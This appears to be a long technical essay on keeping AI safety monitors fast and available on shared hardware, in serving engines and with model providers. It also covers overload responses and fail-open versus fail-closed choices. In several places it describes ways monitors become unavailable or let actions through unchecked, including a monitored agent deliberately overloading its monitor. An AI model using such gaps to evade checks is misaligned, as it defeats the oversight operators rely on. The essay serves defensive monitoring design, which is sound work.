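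Nvidia's Grace Hopper machines connect the host processor to the GPU with a much faster link than PCIe, but MIG slices share that link too. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer speed depends on how a program moves its data. With ordinary copy commands, a slice received data from the host at about 44 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 on an undivided GPU. Bigger slices were no faster, and the researchers suspect a software bug. At these speeds, copying a 16-gigabyte monitoring model from host memory would take about a third of a second on a slice, compared with a twentieth on an undivided GPU.

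Programs can also read and write host memory directly from their kernels, which avoids the limit on copy commands. MIG therefore doesn't stop a neighbour on even the smallest slice, with one-eighth of the GPU's memory, from using nearly all of the link's capacity from GPU to host.

### Congestion on the network

An evaluation exchanges data over the network if it runs across several servers or if its agent uses tools on other machines. A bandwidth limit caps how much each job may send. A traffic class gives a job's packets their own queue in the switches and network cards, so they don't have to wait behind another class's packets. Network cards typically support only eight classes, so on a busy cluster many jobs have to share a class.

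Sharing a class is especially risky on a lossless network. Ordinary networks drop packets when a switch runs out of buffer space, and the sender resends them. Many AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between two machines' memories without involving either operating system. RDMA slows down badly when packets are lost, so a switch that is running out of space signals the previous switch to pause.

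The pause applies to every packet of that class on the link. Suppose a monitor and a research job both send packets of that class from switch A to switch B. The research job's packets go to an overloaded server, while the monitor's go to an idle one. When B's buffer fills with research packets, B signals A to pause, and the monitor's packets wait at A even though their destination is free. If A's buffer then fills, A pauses the machines and switches that send to it, and the delay spreads to jobs that never use switch B.

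Putting the monitor's traffic in a separate class prevents this particular delay. Congestion control, which signals senders to slow down before a buffer fills, makes pauses rarer, but a sudden burst can fill the buffer before the senders react.

### The network card's caches and processing units

Jobs also share resources inside the network card that bandwidth limits don't protect. An RDMA card has processing units that carry out requests, and small caches that hold information about open connections and the memory each program has made available. A job can exhaust these resources while sending very little data.

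Kong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding RDMA Microarchitecture Resources for Performance Isolation*, gave each of two jobs half the bandwidth of a 100-gigabit network card. The first job received its 50 gigabits per second until the second began sending traffic designed to exhaust one of the card's internal resources. That traffic used only 1 gigabit per second, but it reduced the first job's bandwidth to 2 gigabits per second.

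Some of the most damaging behaviour involved no data transfer. In a test without isolation, the neighbour repeatedly cancelled the card's access to blocks of memory. The victim's bandwidth fell from 96.6 to 48.0 gigabits per second, and its miss rate in one of the card's caches rose from 17.2% to 49.1%. The researchers suspect that each cancellation makes the card discard the whole cache.

Kong and colleagues turned such cases into a test suite called Husky and ran it on five set-ups that used the network card's isolation features, a software rate limiter called Justitia, or both. All five failed some of the tests, where a failure meant that a job lost more than a quarter of the bandwidth it should have had.

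One experiment shows how this could affect a training run. Training across several GPUs relies on allreduce, which adds up every worker's results and sends the total back to all of them. Kong and colleagues ran allreduce on four servers with the card's isolation features switched on, and put a hostile neighbour on two of them.

| Neighbour's behaviour | Neighbour's traffic, gigabits per second | Fall in allreduce speed |
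|---|---|---|
| Sending as much data as its limit allowed | About 50 | Negligible |
| Sending small messages that fill the PCIe link | Almost 50 | 27.3% |
| Using many connections and memory regions | Under 7 | Almost half |
| Sending messages that the receiver wasn't ready for | Under 0.5 | Stopped completely |

The isolation features therefore protected bandwidth well but the card's other resources poorly. Every worker waits for the slowest, so interference on two servers delayed all four. If a training run spends 30% of its time on allreduce and allreduce runs at half speed, each training step takes 30% longer.

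These neighbours were synthetic programs written to interfere with other jobs, so two ordinary training jobs would probably disturb each other less. But sending to a receiver that isn't ready is an easy programming mistake, and research clusters run a lot of unfinished code. Many AI servers have a separate network card for each GPU, which protects jobs that use whole GPUs from this problem, but jobs on slices of the same GPU would normally share its card. The size of the effect may differ on the newest AI servers, which have much faster network cards than the 100-gigabit ones used in the experiments.

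*Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) explains why counting bytes or packets can't prevent one job from overusing a shared network card. An 8-byte request that compares and swaps a value in another machine's memory looks the same size on the network as an 8-byte message, but takes the card much more work. The system puts a programmable PCIe switch between the card and the host. The switch monitors each job's requests and identifies from the memory addresses which job is using which of the card's resources. If a job uses too much, Harmonic sends it false congestion warnings, and the card's existing congestion control slows it down.

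Lou and colleagues report that Harmonic is the first system to pass Husky and that it gives a database up to 1.4 times the throughput of the best alternative. Their prototype's PCIe hardware limits it to 25-gigabit cards. They say a large technology company is building the design into its next generation of network cards. Until such hardware is available, a monitor that depends on RDMA is safest with its own network card.

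### Power and cooling

Every GPU has a power limit and lowers its clock speed when it would otherwise exceed that limit. MIG slices on the same GPU share the limit, so they can slow each other down, as the two jobs on the Jetson Orin Nano did.

Schieffer and colleagues found the same kind of interference on a Grace Hopper GPU with a 700-watt limit. A small language-model training job running alone on the GPU drew 500 to 650 watts, and the clock speed stayed steady. When seven copies ran in seven MIG slices, their combined power exceeded 700 watts and the clock speed repeatedly dropped. A monitor in one of those slices would have slowed down because of work in the other six.

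Dividing the GPU had the opposite effect on a quantum-computing simulation. One copy on the whole GPU reached the power limit, and the clock fell from 1,980 to 1,815 megahertz. Seven copies in seven slices drew at most 670 watts and didn't slow the clock, because each slice's limited memory bandwidth kept its multiprocessors less busy. An operator therefore can't predict whether the GPU will slow down from the number of busy slices alone.

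The researchers don't give a figure for the drop with seven training jobs. If it matched the simulation's drop of about 8%, a monitor that takes 0.7 seconds to read a transcript in its slice would take about 0.76 seconds. Writing the verdict would probably slow down less, because its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

It is also hard to tell which neighbour is responsible, because the GPU's power meter measures all the slices together. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) used power models to estimate each slice's share, but with two slices idle, the estimates added up to around 70 watts more than the whole GPU was drawing.

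Heat can have the same effect as power. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot. In an air-cooled server, the air may pass over one component before it reaches the next, so a busy GPU can warm its neighbour and slow it down. Some data centres also cap the power of a whole server or rack, so jobs on separate GPUs can slow each other down.

Heracles limited power use on CPUs by lowering the clock speed of the cores running background jobs, but not of those running the service. An operator can't do this for individual slices of a GPU, but can fix the whole GPU's clock at a speed it can sustain with every slice busy. If that speed were 1,815 megahertz, every job would give up about 8% of the top clock speed in quiet periods, but the monitor's clock speed would stay the same whatever its neighbours were doing.

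## Priority and fairness in shared model serving

A monitor's verdicts can be late even when its host, network and power are protected, because most monitors are calls to a language model that may also be answering other requests. The program that runs the model, called a serving engine, loads a copy of the weights onto one or more GPUs and works on many requests at once. The cluster scheduler treats the whole engine as a single job, so even if that job has top priority, a monitor's request can wait behind customer requests inside the engine.

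### Reading prompts and generating tokens

The engine first processes the prompt, which for a monitor is its instructions and the transcript. It handles the prompt's tokens in parallel, so even one long prompt can keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, reading all the weights from memory for each token.

Batching uses one pass through the weights to produce a token for each of several requests. Early engines kept a batch together until its longest answer was finished. With continuous batching, requests can join or leave after any step, so a waiting request can take a finished one's place almost immediately.

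To generate a token, the model's attention mechanism uses a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token in the request, in each layer. The engine stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel parts of the attention mechanism), 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A 100,000-token transcript therefore occupies about 33 gigabytes.

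If the 140-gigabyte model from earlier sections has this layout, it can't process the transcript on two H100s, because its weights leave only 20 gigabytes free. Four H100s leave 180 gigabytes, enough for five such transcripts if we ignore other uses of memory. Some models need less memory per token. *Vesta* (2026) reports that a 64,000-token request to a model called Hy3 takes 10 gigabytes, which is a little under half as much per token.

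### How requests delay each other

At each step, the engine reads the weights and every request's attention state from memory, so steps take longer as the batch grows. The next table shows the effect for the model on four H100s, assuming they use their full combined bandwidth of 13.4 terabytes per second.

| 100,000-token transcripts in the batch | Time per token | Time for a 200-token verdict | Tokens per second, all requests |
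|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 ms | 2.6 s | 78 |
| 3 | 17.8 ms | 3.6 s | 169 |
| 5 | 22.7 ms | 4.5 s | 220 |

The fullest batch does almost three times as much total work, but each verdict takes 75% longer to write. *Llumnix* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in smaller models, where a generation step took up to 2.6 times as long in a busy batch, even with requests of the same length.

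Long prompts cause sharper delays. If the engine can read 10,000 tokens per second, a 100,000-token transcript takes 10 seconds, and reading it all at once would hold up everyone else's answers for that long. Many engines read new prompts as soon as there is memory for them, because this fills the batch and raises throughput. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports pauses of several seconds in the middle of answers from vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. It also reports that steps combining generation with reading a whole prompt took up to 28.3 times as long as generation alone.

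The engine can also run out of memory partway through an answer. The length of each answer isn't known in advance, and reserving enough memory for the longest possible one would waste most of it. vLLM instead allocates memory in small blocks as answers grow. More requests then fit, but if several grow at once, the engine has to evict one. It can discard the evicted request's attention state and recompute it later, or copy the state to host memory and bring it back.

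Evictions can happen even when average memory use is well below capacity. Sun and colleagues ran a model with 7 billion weights in vLLM at an average memory load of 62%, and vLLM evicted 8% of requests at least once. The request at the 99th percentile for time per token was evicted twice and lost 50 seconds in total. Evictions cause especially long delays for a monitor because its transcripts are long. At the speeds assumed above, recomputing the state for 100,000 tokens takes 10 seconds, while copying that state (33 gigabytes) over a 25-gigabyte-per-second link takes 1.3 seconds each way.

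Small blocks make copying inefficient. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced vLLM, found that recomputing was more efficient with small blocks and copying was more efficient with large ones. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes a system that estimates the overhead of each method before choosing.

Inference engines often evict the request with the lowest priority, according to *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Under first-come, first-served scheduling, that tends to be the newest request, so an engine could evict an urgent check that has just arrived and keep an hour-old batch job.

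Adding more copies of the model doesn't fully solve the memory problem, because a request's attention state normally has to fit within one copy's memory. If four copies each have 20 gigabytes free, the cluster has 80 gigabytes free but still can't start a transcript whose attention state needs 33. Sun and colleagues ran four copies of a small model and found that requests waited most of the time, even though the combined free memory would have been enough for at least three of the four requests at the front of the queues.

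### Splitting long prompts

Agrawal and colleagues' Sarathi-Serve processes prompts in chunks. Each step has a token budget, such as 512. The system fills it first with the next token of every answer in progress, then with the next part of any partly processed prompt, and finally with new prompts. A 100,000-token transcript takes about 200 steps, and at 10,000 tokens per second each step lasts roughly 50 milliseconds. Other answers therefore slow down during the roughly 10 seconds it takes to process the transcript, but they don't stop.

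The researchers tested the parts of this method separately on a model with 34 billion weights, using two A100s. The requests were for summaries of scientific papers, with a median prompt of about 7,000 tokens.

| Method | Median time to first token | p99 gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompts in the same steps as generation | 3.78 s | 1.38 s |
| Chunks in separate steps | 5.38 s | 0.20 s |
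| Chunks in the same steps as generation | 3.90 s | 0.17 s |

The full method cut the p99 gap by almost 90% and barely changed the wait for the first token. Shorter gaps also let an engine accept more requests within a given latency limit. Compared with vLLM, capacity rose by up to 2.6 times for a model with 7 billion weights and up to 5.6 times for one with 180 billion. Reading a prompt in chunks of 512 tokens took up to about 25% longer than reading it whole, but chunks of 2,048 tokens added almost no time.

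A monitor benefits less from chunking than a chatbot does, because it reads a lot and writes little. In the running example, it spends 10 seconds reading and only 2.6 seconds writing when it has the engine to itself. Chunking limits how much other users' prompts delay the writing, but it can make the reading slightly longer, and it doesn't shorten the request's wait in the queue.

Another approach is to read prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another. This removes the interference between the two phases, but the servers must send 33 gigabytes of attention state over the network for each long transcript. Servers that only read prompts also leave much of their memory unused.

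### Fair shares by token

Even with chunking, a client who sends thousands of requests can fill the queue. Limiting each client's requests per minute prevents this, but it also rejects requests even when there is spare capacity. Clients can still get very different amounts of service from the same number of requests, because some requests are much longer than others.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) proposes a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. It counts the tokens processed for each client, and in the paper's tests an output token counts twice as much as an input token. When the batch has room, the scheduler adds a request from the waiting client with the lowest count. If a client returns after an idle period, the scheduler raises its count to the lowest among the waiting clients, so clients cannot build up credit while idle.

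In one test, a client sent a steady 30 requests per minute, less than half of the server's capacity, while a second client increased its traffic until it exceeded half. The first client's response time barely changed. Another test replayed traffic from 27 clients, based on a real chatbot service. The server processed 779 tokens per second with the counter and 340 with a limit of five requests per minute for each client. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747, but heavy users then slowed everyone down again.

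Sheng and colleagues also proved a bound on how unequal the service can become. If two clients always have requests waiting, the service they receive never differs by more than twice the larger of the longest prompt's weighted size and the weighted number of tokens that fit in a batch. In the four-H100 example, about 550,000 tokens fit, so with a weight of two the bound is about 2.2 million weighted tokens, or 22 long transcripts. The difference should usually be much smaller, but an operator can't use this proof to promise a tighter limit.

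### Why a monitor needs priority

A fair scheduler gives clients equal shares, which may be less than a monitor needs. If a monitor shares a model with nine busy clients, it gets 10% of the service. If it needs 20%, its backlog grows even though the scheduler is working as intended. Because clients can't save up credit, a monitor that used little of its share overnight gets no extra service when many flags arrive in the morning.

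A weighted version of the counter can give the monitor a larger share, but that share shrinks as more clients become busy. If the monitor has a weight of 2.25 and the other nine clients have a weight of 1 each, the monitor gets 20%. If nine more busy clients join, its share falls to 11%. Someone has to keep adjusting the weight, or the operator has to guarantee the monitor a fixed percentage.

A share of tokens also doesn't limit delay very well. Sheng and colleagues proved that a client with nothing running or waiting will have its next request started within a fixed time, regardless of how many requests other clients send. But that time grows with the number of clients and is roughly ten minutes or more for the 27-client test. Requests started much sooner in practice, but a monitor with a deadline of seconds still needs its requests to go first.

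Llumnix, a system Sun and colleagues built at Alibaba, manages several copies of a model and can move requests between them. It places urgent requests earlier in the queue and reserves extra memory for them while they run. For example, to limit how many other requests share a copy that can hold 13,600 tokens, Llumnix can count an urgent request as using about 12,000 tokens more than it does. The copy then looks full, so ordinary load balancing moves other requests elsewhere.

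These moves paused a request for only 20 to 30 milliseconds, regardless of its length. Attention state for earlier tokens never changes, so Llumnix copies it while the model keeps generating, and pauses only to copy the state from the last step. Recomputing the state instead paused an 8,000-token request for 3.5 seconds on a model with 30 billion weights.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 16 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and marked 10% of the requests as urgent. The urgent requests finished 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast on average as they did without priorities, and their 99th-percentile wait for a first token was 3.6 to 10 times shorter. Ordinary requests took at most 4.5% longer on average.

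Those are good results with little downside, but the requests were short, with prompts averaging 128 tokens. Moving a 33-gigabyte request over the experiment's 64-gigabit network would take about 4 seconds, and a 200-token verdict would usually be finished by then. Llumnix moves shorter, less urgent requests first, which suits a monitor, but the other copies need room for them. Llumnix would also have much less spare room if an incident made half of all requests urgent.

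### Newer schedulers

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 combine priorities with deadlines. *ProServe* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler developed mainly at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Each token delivered on time earns points, with more for important clients, and the scheduler tries to maximise the total. It scored up to 35% higher than the systems it was compared with.

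This scoring could work badly for a monitor because its verdicts are short. If every token counts equally, a 200-token verdict with a weight of 4 earns up to 800 points, while a 1,000-token customer answer with a weight of 1 earns up to 1,000. An operator would have to give the monitor a very high weight or make its first token worth much more. Strict priority is simpler, but Huang and colleagues rejected it because it made too many ordinary requests late. That is less of a problem when the monitor's load is small.

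In their tests, serving the earliest deadline first worked well under light load, but beyond a certain load, too many requests became urgent at once and many missed their deadlines. Serving short requests first worked better under heavy load, but it delays long requests, and a monitor's transcripts are often among the longest in the queue.

*Cascade* (2026) ranks requests partly by how much longer they can wait. This allowance starts as the target time for the first token minus the predicted time to read the prompt. For example, a long transcript with a 12-second target that takes 10 seconds to read can wait 2 seconds. A short question with a 5-second target that takes 0.1 seconds to read can wait 4.9 seconds, so the transcript should go first even though its deadline is later.

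Other systems reuse attention state so that the model has less to read. If a monitor checks an agent after every turn, most of each transcript is the same as last time. With 90% of a 100,000-token transcript already stored, reading takes about 1 second instead of 10. *Vesta* describes traffic in which 80.6% of requests reused stored state for at least 90% of their prompt. But the engine has to store the 33 gigabytes of attention state between checks, and a monitor can't use the agent's stored state if it is a different model.

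Favouring requests with stored state can also delay those without it. *HAServe* (2026) describes a test in which 112 short requests were ahead of 16 long ones whose prompts were partly stored. Serving the long requests first more than doubled the short ones' latency and raised average latency across all requests by about two-thirds, although the total computation was the same. A monitor's check of a new conversation could be one of those short requests.

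With any scheduler, delays can be longer than the earlier queueing formulas suggest. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) points out that evictions add work and that a memory shortage can slow the server.

### What model providers promise

Many companies run their monitors on a model provider's servers and can't choose the scheduler, but they can choose among service tiers. *Service tiers*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, describes the standard tier as having "best-effort availability". The Priority Tier serves requests ahead of others, up to a committed number of tokens per minute, and "targets 99.5 percent uptime". The target allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month and doesn't limit how long a request takes.

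By November 2026, Anthropic had stopped selling Priority Tier. Existing customers could keep using it, but not with several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A customer that upgraded its monitor to one of those models would lose priority for the monitor's requests.

OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a tier, priced by the token, that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard tier. It was called Priority processing until July 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, the tier "does not include a latency SLA" (service-level agreement, a contractual commitment). For GPT-5.6 and earlier models, customers with eligible enterprise agreements may receive credits when OpenAI misses its latency target.

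Provisioned throughput reserves an amount of capacity. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, has a Reserved tier for applications that "cannot tolerate any downtime", according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*. Customers reserve input and output tokens per minute separately. OpenAI also sells bundles of tokens per minute through its Scale Tier.

| Product | What the customer gets | Kind of promise |
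|---|---|---|
| Anthropic standard tier | "Best-effort availability" | Neither availability nor latency |
| Anthropic Priority Tier, no longer sold | Priority up to a committed rate, with a 99.5% uptime target | Availability |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 and earlier | Faster tokens, and credits under some contracts | Latency, for some customers |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-6 Astra | Faster tokens | No latency commitment |
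| AWS Reserved tier | Reserved tokens per minute | Availability |

Priority can depend on spare capacity. Mistral's *Priority Tier* puts eligible requests ahead of standard traffic only if they are within the customer's agreed limits and priority capacity is available for that model and region.

A commitment of one million input tokens per minute covers only ten checks of 100,000-token transcripts per minute. Caching raises that number, because Anthropic counts a token read from its cache as 0.1 tokens and a token written to the short-term cache as 1.25. If 90% of each transcript is already cached and the rest is written to the cache, each check counts as 21,500 tokens, and the same commitment covers about 46 checks per minute.

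A customer can also lose its faster service if its traffic grows suddenly. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, a monitor's traffic takes at least half an hour to triple, which is as long as OpenAI's own limit for issuing an alert. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that downgrades are rare and happen only when the service is also running slowly. But a monitor is likely to need more capacity during a general rise in demand. All of a customer's traffic counts towards the limit, so a product launch could slow the monitor's requests.

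Ordinary rate limits link a monitor to its neighbours in the same way. According to *Rate limits*, Anthropic enforces its limits across a whole organisation, and they cover both standard and priority traffic. OpenAI's fast and standard requests to the same model also share a limit. Paying for a faster tier therefore doesn't give the monitor a separate limit, and the company's agents can still use up the shared one.

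A rate limit caps usage but doesn't reserve capacity. A company can still use rate limits to keep its own products from crowding out its monitor. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for individual workspaces, so a company with an overall limit of 4 million tokens per minute could cap its other workspaces at a combined 3 million and leave 1 million for the monitor. Running the monitor on a different model family can also help. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Claude Platform on AWS pools limits by model family, so a monitor on a Haiku model doesn't share a limit with agents on Opus models.

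### A deployment of its own

A company with strict deadlines can run separate copies of the model that serve only the monitor, so that other people's prompts can't delay it, fill its memory or use up its place in the queue. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach: when they gave each priority class its own servers, sized for its average load, high-priority requests did well. Lower-priority requests suffered because their servers became overloaded while the high-priority servers sat idle.

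As with any hard reservation, part of the cost is capacity that sits idle outside peaks. If the monitor needs eight four-GPU servers at its peak but uses half that capacity on average, an average of 16 GPUs are idle. At $2 per GPU-hour, they cost about $23,000 a month. Small monitors waste a larger share of their capacity. One that needs 30% of a server still needs a second server in case the first fails, so average utilisation across the two is only 15%.

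Separate deployments also make batches smaller. In the earlier four-H100 example, a server generated 220 tokens per second with five transcripts but only 78 with one. A server can therefore be always busy yet do only about a third of the work it could, and a dashboard that tracks only whether its GPUs are busy would not show this.

The company can lend out some of this capacity, as with other reservations. If the borrowed capacity runs the same model, the company can reclaim it for the monitor faster than it could reclaim whole GPUs, because the model is already loaded. The engine has to put the monitor's requests first, evict the borrowers' requests when memory runs short, and process prompts in small chunks. Without those controls, lending brings back the interference that the separate deployment was meant to remove.

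Monitors can also delay each other on a dedicated deployment. If an inline monitor that checks 500-token actions shares a server with an after-the-fact monitor that reads 100,000-token transcripts, the short checks can wait behind the long ones. The inline monitor should have its own copies of the model, or at least strict priority over the transcript reviews, which can usually wait a few minutes.

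## What happens when a monitor runs short of capacity

Even a monitor with its own deployment can fall behind if more work arrives than its operator planned for. Suppose it can check 100 requests per second and receives 120 per second for ten minutes. The queue grows by 20 requests per second and reaches 12,000, so a request that arrives at the end of the ten minutes waits two minutes. If arrivals then fall to 80 per second, the monitor needs another ten minutes to clear the queue. If they fall only to 95, it needs 40 minutes, and at 100 the queue never gets shorter.

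### What a two-minute delay does

An inline monitor starts missing its time limit long before the delay reaches two minutes. If the limit is two seconds, this happens ten seconds into the overload, when 200 requests are waiting. A monitor that takes requests in order of arrival then stays late until the last ten seconds of the recovery. It is busy the whole time and checks all 120,000 requests that arrive over the 20 minutes, but about 118,000 of its verdicts come too late to be useful.

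A cap on the queue prevents most of this. If the monitor turns away new requests whenever 200 are already waiting, it keeps returning 100 verdicts per second on time and turns away about 11,800 requests in total.

The queue also stays short if the agents have to wait for their verdicts. Suppose the 120 requests per second come from 1,200 agents, each of which sends its next action ten seconds after the monitor approves the last one. Once the wait reaches two seconds, each agent sends an action every 12 seconds, so together they send 100 per second and the queue stops growing. Customer traffic doesn't slow down like this, because new users keep arriving however long the existing ones have waited.

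A two-minute delay is minor for an after-the-fact monitor. At this rate of overload, the delay takes two and a half hours to reach 30 minutes, the length of OpenAI's alert and response limits. Agents keep working during the delay, so one that acts every ten seconds takes 12 more actions in two minutes and 180 in 30 minutes.

### Ways to respond

The operator can respond to the shortage in several ways. The table shows what each would cost in the ten-minute overload.

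| Response | Cost in safety | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|
| Block the excess | No action goes ahead unchecked | About 12,000 refused requests |
| Slow the monitored work | No action goes ahead unchecked | Tasks take 20% longer |
| Check a random sample | About 12,000 actions never checked | None |
| Send some checks to a cheaper monitor | Weaker checks on about 13,300 actions | Little or none |
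| Let actions through and review them later | A harmful action has up to two minutes to take effect | None at first, but somebody may have to undo the damage |
| Let actions through when their check times out | From 12,000 to 118,000 actions unchecked, depending on whether the queue has a cap | A wait of up to two seconds |

The lighter monitor in the table uses a tenth as much compute per check as the full monitor. To keep up with 120 requests per second, the operator has to send about 22 to the lighter monitor and 98 to the full one. If the full monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and the lighter one 70%, together they catch about 86%. Random sampling catches 75%, because one action in six goes unchecked. The lighter monitor has to be loaded and running before the overload starts, and it must not depend on whatever has failed.

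Sampling works better against repeated misconduct than against a single harmful act. A plan that needs one harmful action has a one-in-six chance of escaping the sample, but if it needs ten, the chance that all of them escape is about one in 60 million.

An operator can also save capacity by skipping actions that seem unlikely to do harm. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Most file reads, and most edits inside the user's working directory, skip this review, so the classifier mainly checks shell commands and network operations. Under any such rule, the monitor will never catch misconduct in a category it always skips. Checking a small random sample of the skipped actions would reduce that risk and would take little compute.

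### The argument over fail open and fail closed

Whichever of these responses the operator prefers, some checks will not finish, so the system needs a default for unchecked actions. Suppose a share p of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share c of those, and each one does harm H. Letting an unchecked action through then allows, on average, pcH of harm that the monitor would have prevented. Blocking it loses B, the value of the blocked work, which is almost certainly harmless. Failing closed, which means blocking unchecked actions, is better when H/B is greater than 1/(pc).

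If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of those, blocking actions it can't check is worthwhile only if a harmful action does about 111,000 times as much harm as blocking an action does. The harm from reading a public web page is probably well below that threshold, while deleting a production database or opening a route out of a secure environment could easily exceed it. A single default for every action will therefore be wrong for many of them.

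The main disagreement is about whether p stays the same during an overload. Supporters of failing closed can argue that p rises, because misbehaviour can cause overloads. A faulty training run, for example, sets off many flags that need investigating. A monitored agent that can submit work to the same pool as its monitor can also raise the monitor's load, deliberately or not. If harmful actions are 100 times as common during an overload, the ratio needed to justify blocking falls from about 111,000 to about 1,100.

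Failing closed also makes the shortage visible, because users complain when their actions are blocked. A monitor that fails open lets actions through unchecked, which gives users no reason to complain, so it can stay down for weeks unless the system counts missed checks and raises an alarm.

One argument for failing open is that monitors break more often because of a bad configuration change than because of an attack. When that happens, p is no higher than usual, but blocking harms every user at once. B also grows with the length of the outage, since refusing a single request is only a nuisance, while refusing every request for two hours can stop a customer's business. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm, for example by leaving a database partly converted to a new format.

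People may also get rid of a monitor that keeps stopping them. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that people who review every command become the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all prompts and safety checks. A user who switches to it because the monitor is slow loses protection even when the monitor has spare capacity.

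I think the case for failing closed is stronger when an action is hard to reverse, and the case for failing open is stronger otherwise, provided that the operator records every unchecked action and reviews it later. Keeping this record takes few resources, and without it nobody can tell afterwards whether the monitor missed anything that mattered.

### Azure's content filter

Microsoft chose to let the content filter on its Azure OpenAI service fail open. The filter checks users' prompts and the model's answers. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response carries HTTP code 200, which normally means success, along with an error message that the contents are not filtered. An earlier version of the page, *Content filtering*, describes the same behaviour.

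Microsoft advises customers to check for the error message, which leaves them to decide whether to use an unfiltered answer. A customer who wants to fail closed can discard any answer that carries the message. But an application that checks only the HTTP code will treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

Failing open is easier to defend for a chatbot's answer than for an agent's action, because a person usually reads the answer before anything happens. Microsoft also offers guardrails for agents, in preview, that can scan data before an agent sends it to a tool. Microsoft does not state in its overview whether the tool call goes ahead if the scan can't finish.

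Other vendors leave the choice to the customer. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, has one setting that blocks a request when the check itself fails and another that lets the request through. It advises customers to start by only logging violations, then switch to the setting that blocks violations but lets requests through when the check itself fails, so that an outage at the check's provider doesn't take down their application.

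### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and complies with policies such as quotas. Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). In late May, Google had added a quota check to Service Control that didn't handle errors properly. On 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly worldwide.

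Requests failed because they couldn't pass the check. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) listed Gmail, Google Drive and Spotify among the affected services. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reported that GitLab, a service for storing and building software, was disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes.

Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks fails. This is sensible for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for an hour or two. It could be dangerous for authorisation, because strangers might get access to private data. Google did not specify which checks would fail open.

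Reliability goals can work against enforcement. An engineer responsible for uptime sees a check as one more component that can bring down the product, and the obvious fix is to let the product "fail open", or keep running without the check when it fails. If the check is a safety monitor, the product loses that protection whenever the monitor breaks. A developer that adopted "fail open" as a general engineering rule after an outage could apply it to its monitors without anyone on the safety team agreeing to it.

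The outage also delayed Google's first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began, because the service that hosts its status page was down. Some customers' own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and stopped working, which left them without any signal. An alarm that counts unchecked actions should therefore run on different infrastructure from the monitor.

### Two systems that stop when the check stops

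On 27 February 2026, a different Google check failed with the opposite result. A configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models, and the service lost capacity. Google Cloud (2026) reported that customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. In effect the system failed closed, although Google does not use that term or say whether the system refused every request the filter couldn't check.

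Customers with provisioned throughput also got errors, most of which stopped at 6:00 a.m. Pacific time, 20 minutes before most of the pay-as-you-go customers' errors did. Their reservation covered the model, but each request also depended on a filter that all customers shared. A company that runs its monitor on a provider's model has the same weakness, because a failure in the provider's safety filter can stop the monitor.

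In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's servers review the agent's actions as part of the same requests that run the model. If the server returns no verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code is designed to fail closed and deny the action. Claude Code can also stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the server doesn't review a session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier instead.

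Anthropic applies a looser rule to finished work. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a second agent, and the classifier reviews that agent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning to verify the work before acting on it. The classifier can normally still intervene later, because it also reviews the main agent's next actions.

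### When an overload outlasts its cause

In the opening example, the queue cleared once arrivals fell to 80 per second. It might never have cleared if the senders had retried. Suppose each sender gives up after two seconds and retries up to three times, while the monitor goes on processing the abandoned requests. During the overload every attempt times out, so 80 new requests per second become 320 attempts. The monitor can handle only 100 per second, so the next requests time out as well, and it stays permanently behind on the same traffic it could handle before the overload.

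Engineers call this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

| Retries after a timeout | Attempts per second from 80 new requests | New requests per second at which the queue starts to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Below 100 |
| One | 160 | Below 50 |
| Three | 320 | Below 25 |

With three retries, the operator would have to turn away more than two-thirds of normal traffic to recover. Retries at several layers make this worse. If the agent, the program that forwards its requests, and the monitor's client software each make up to three attempts, a single check can become 27. Evictions in a serving engine can also create a feedback loop, because they add work when the engine is already overloaded.

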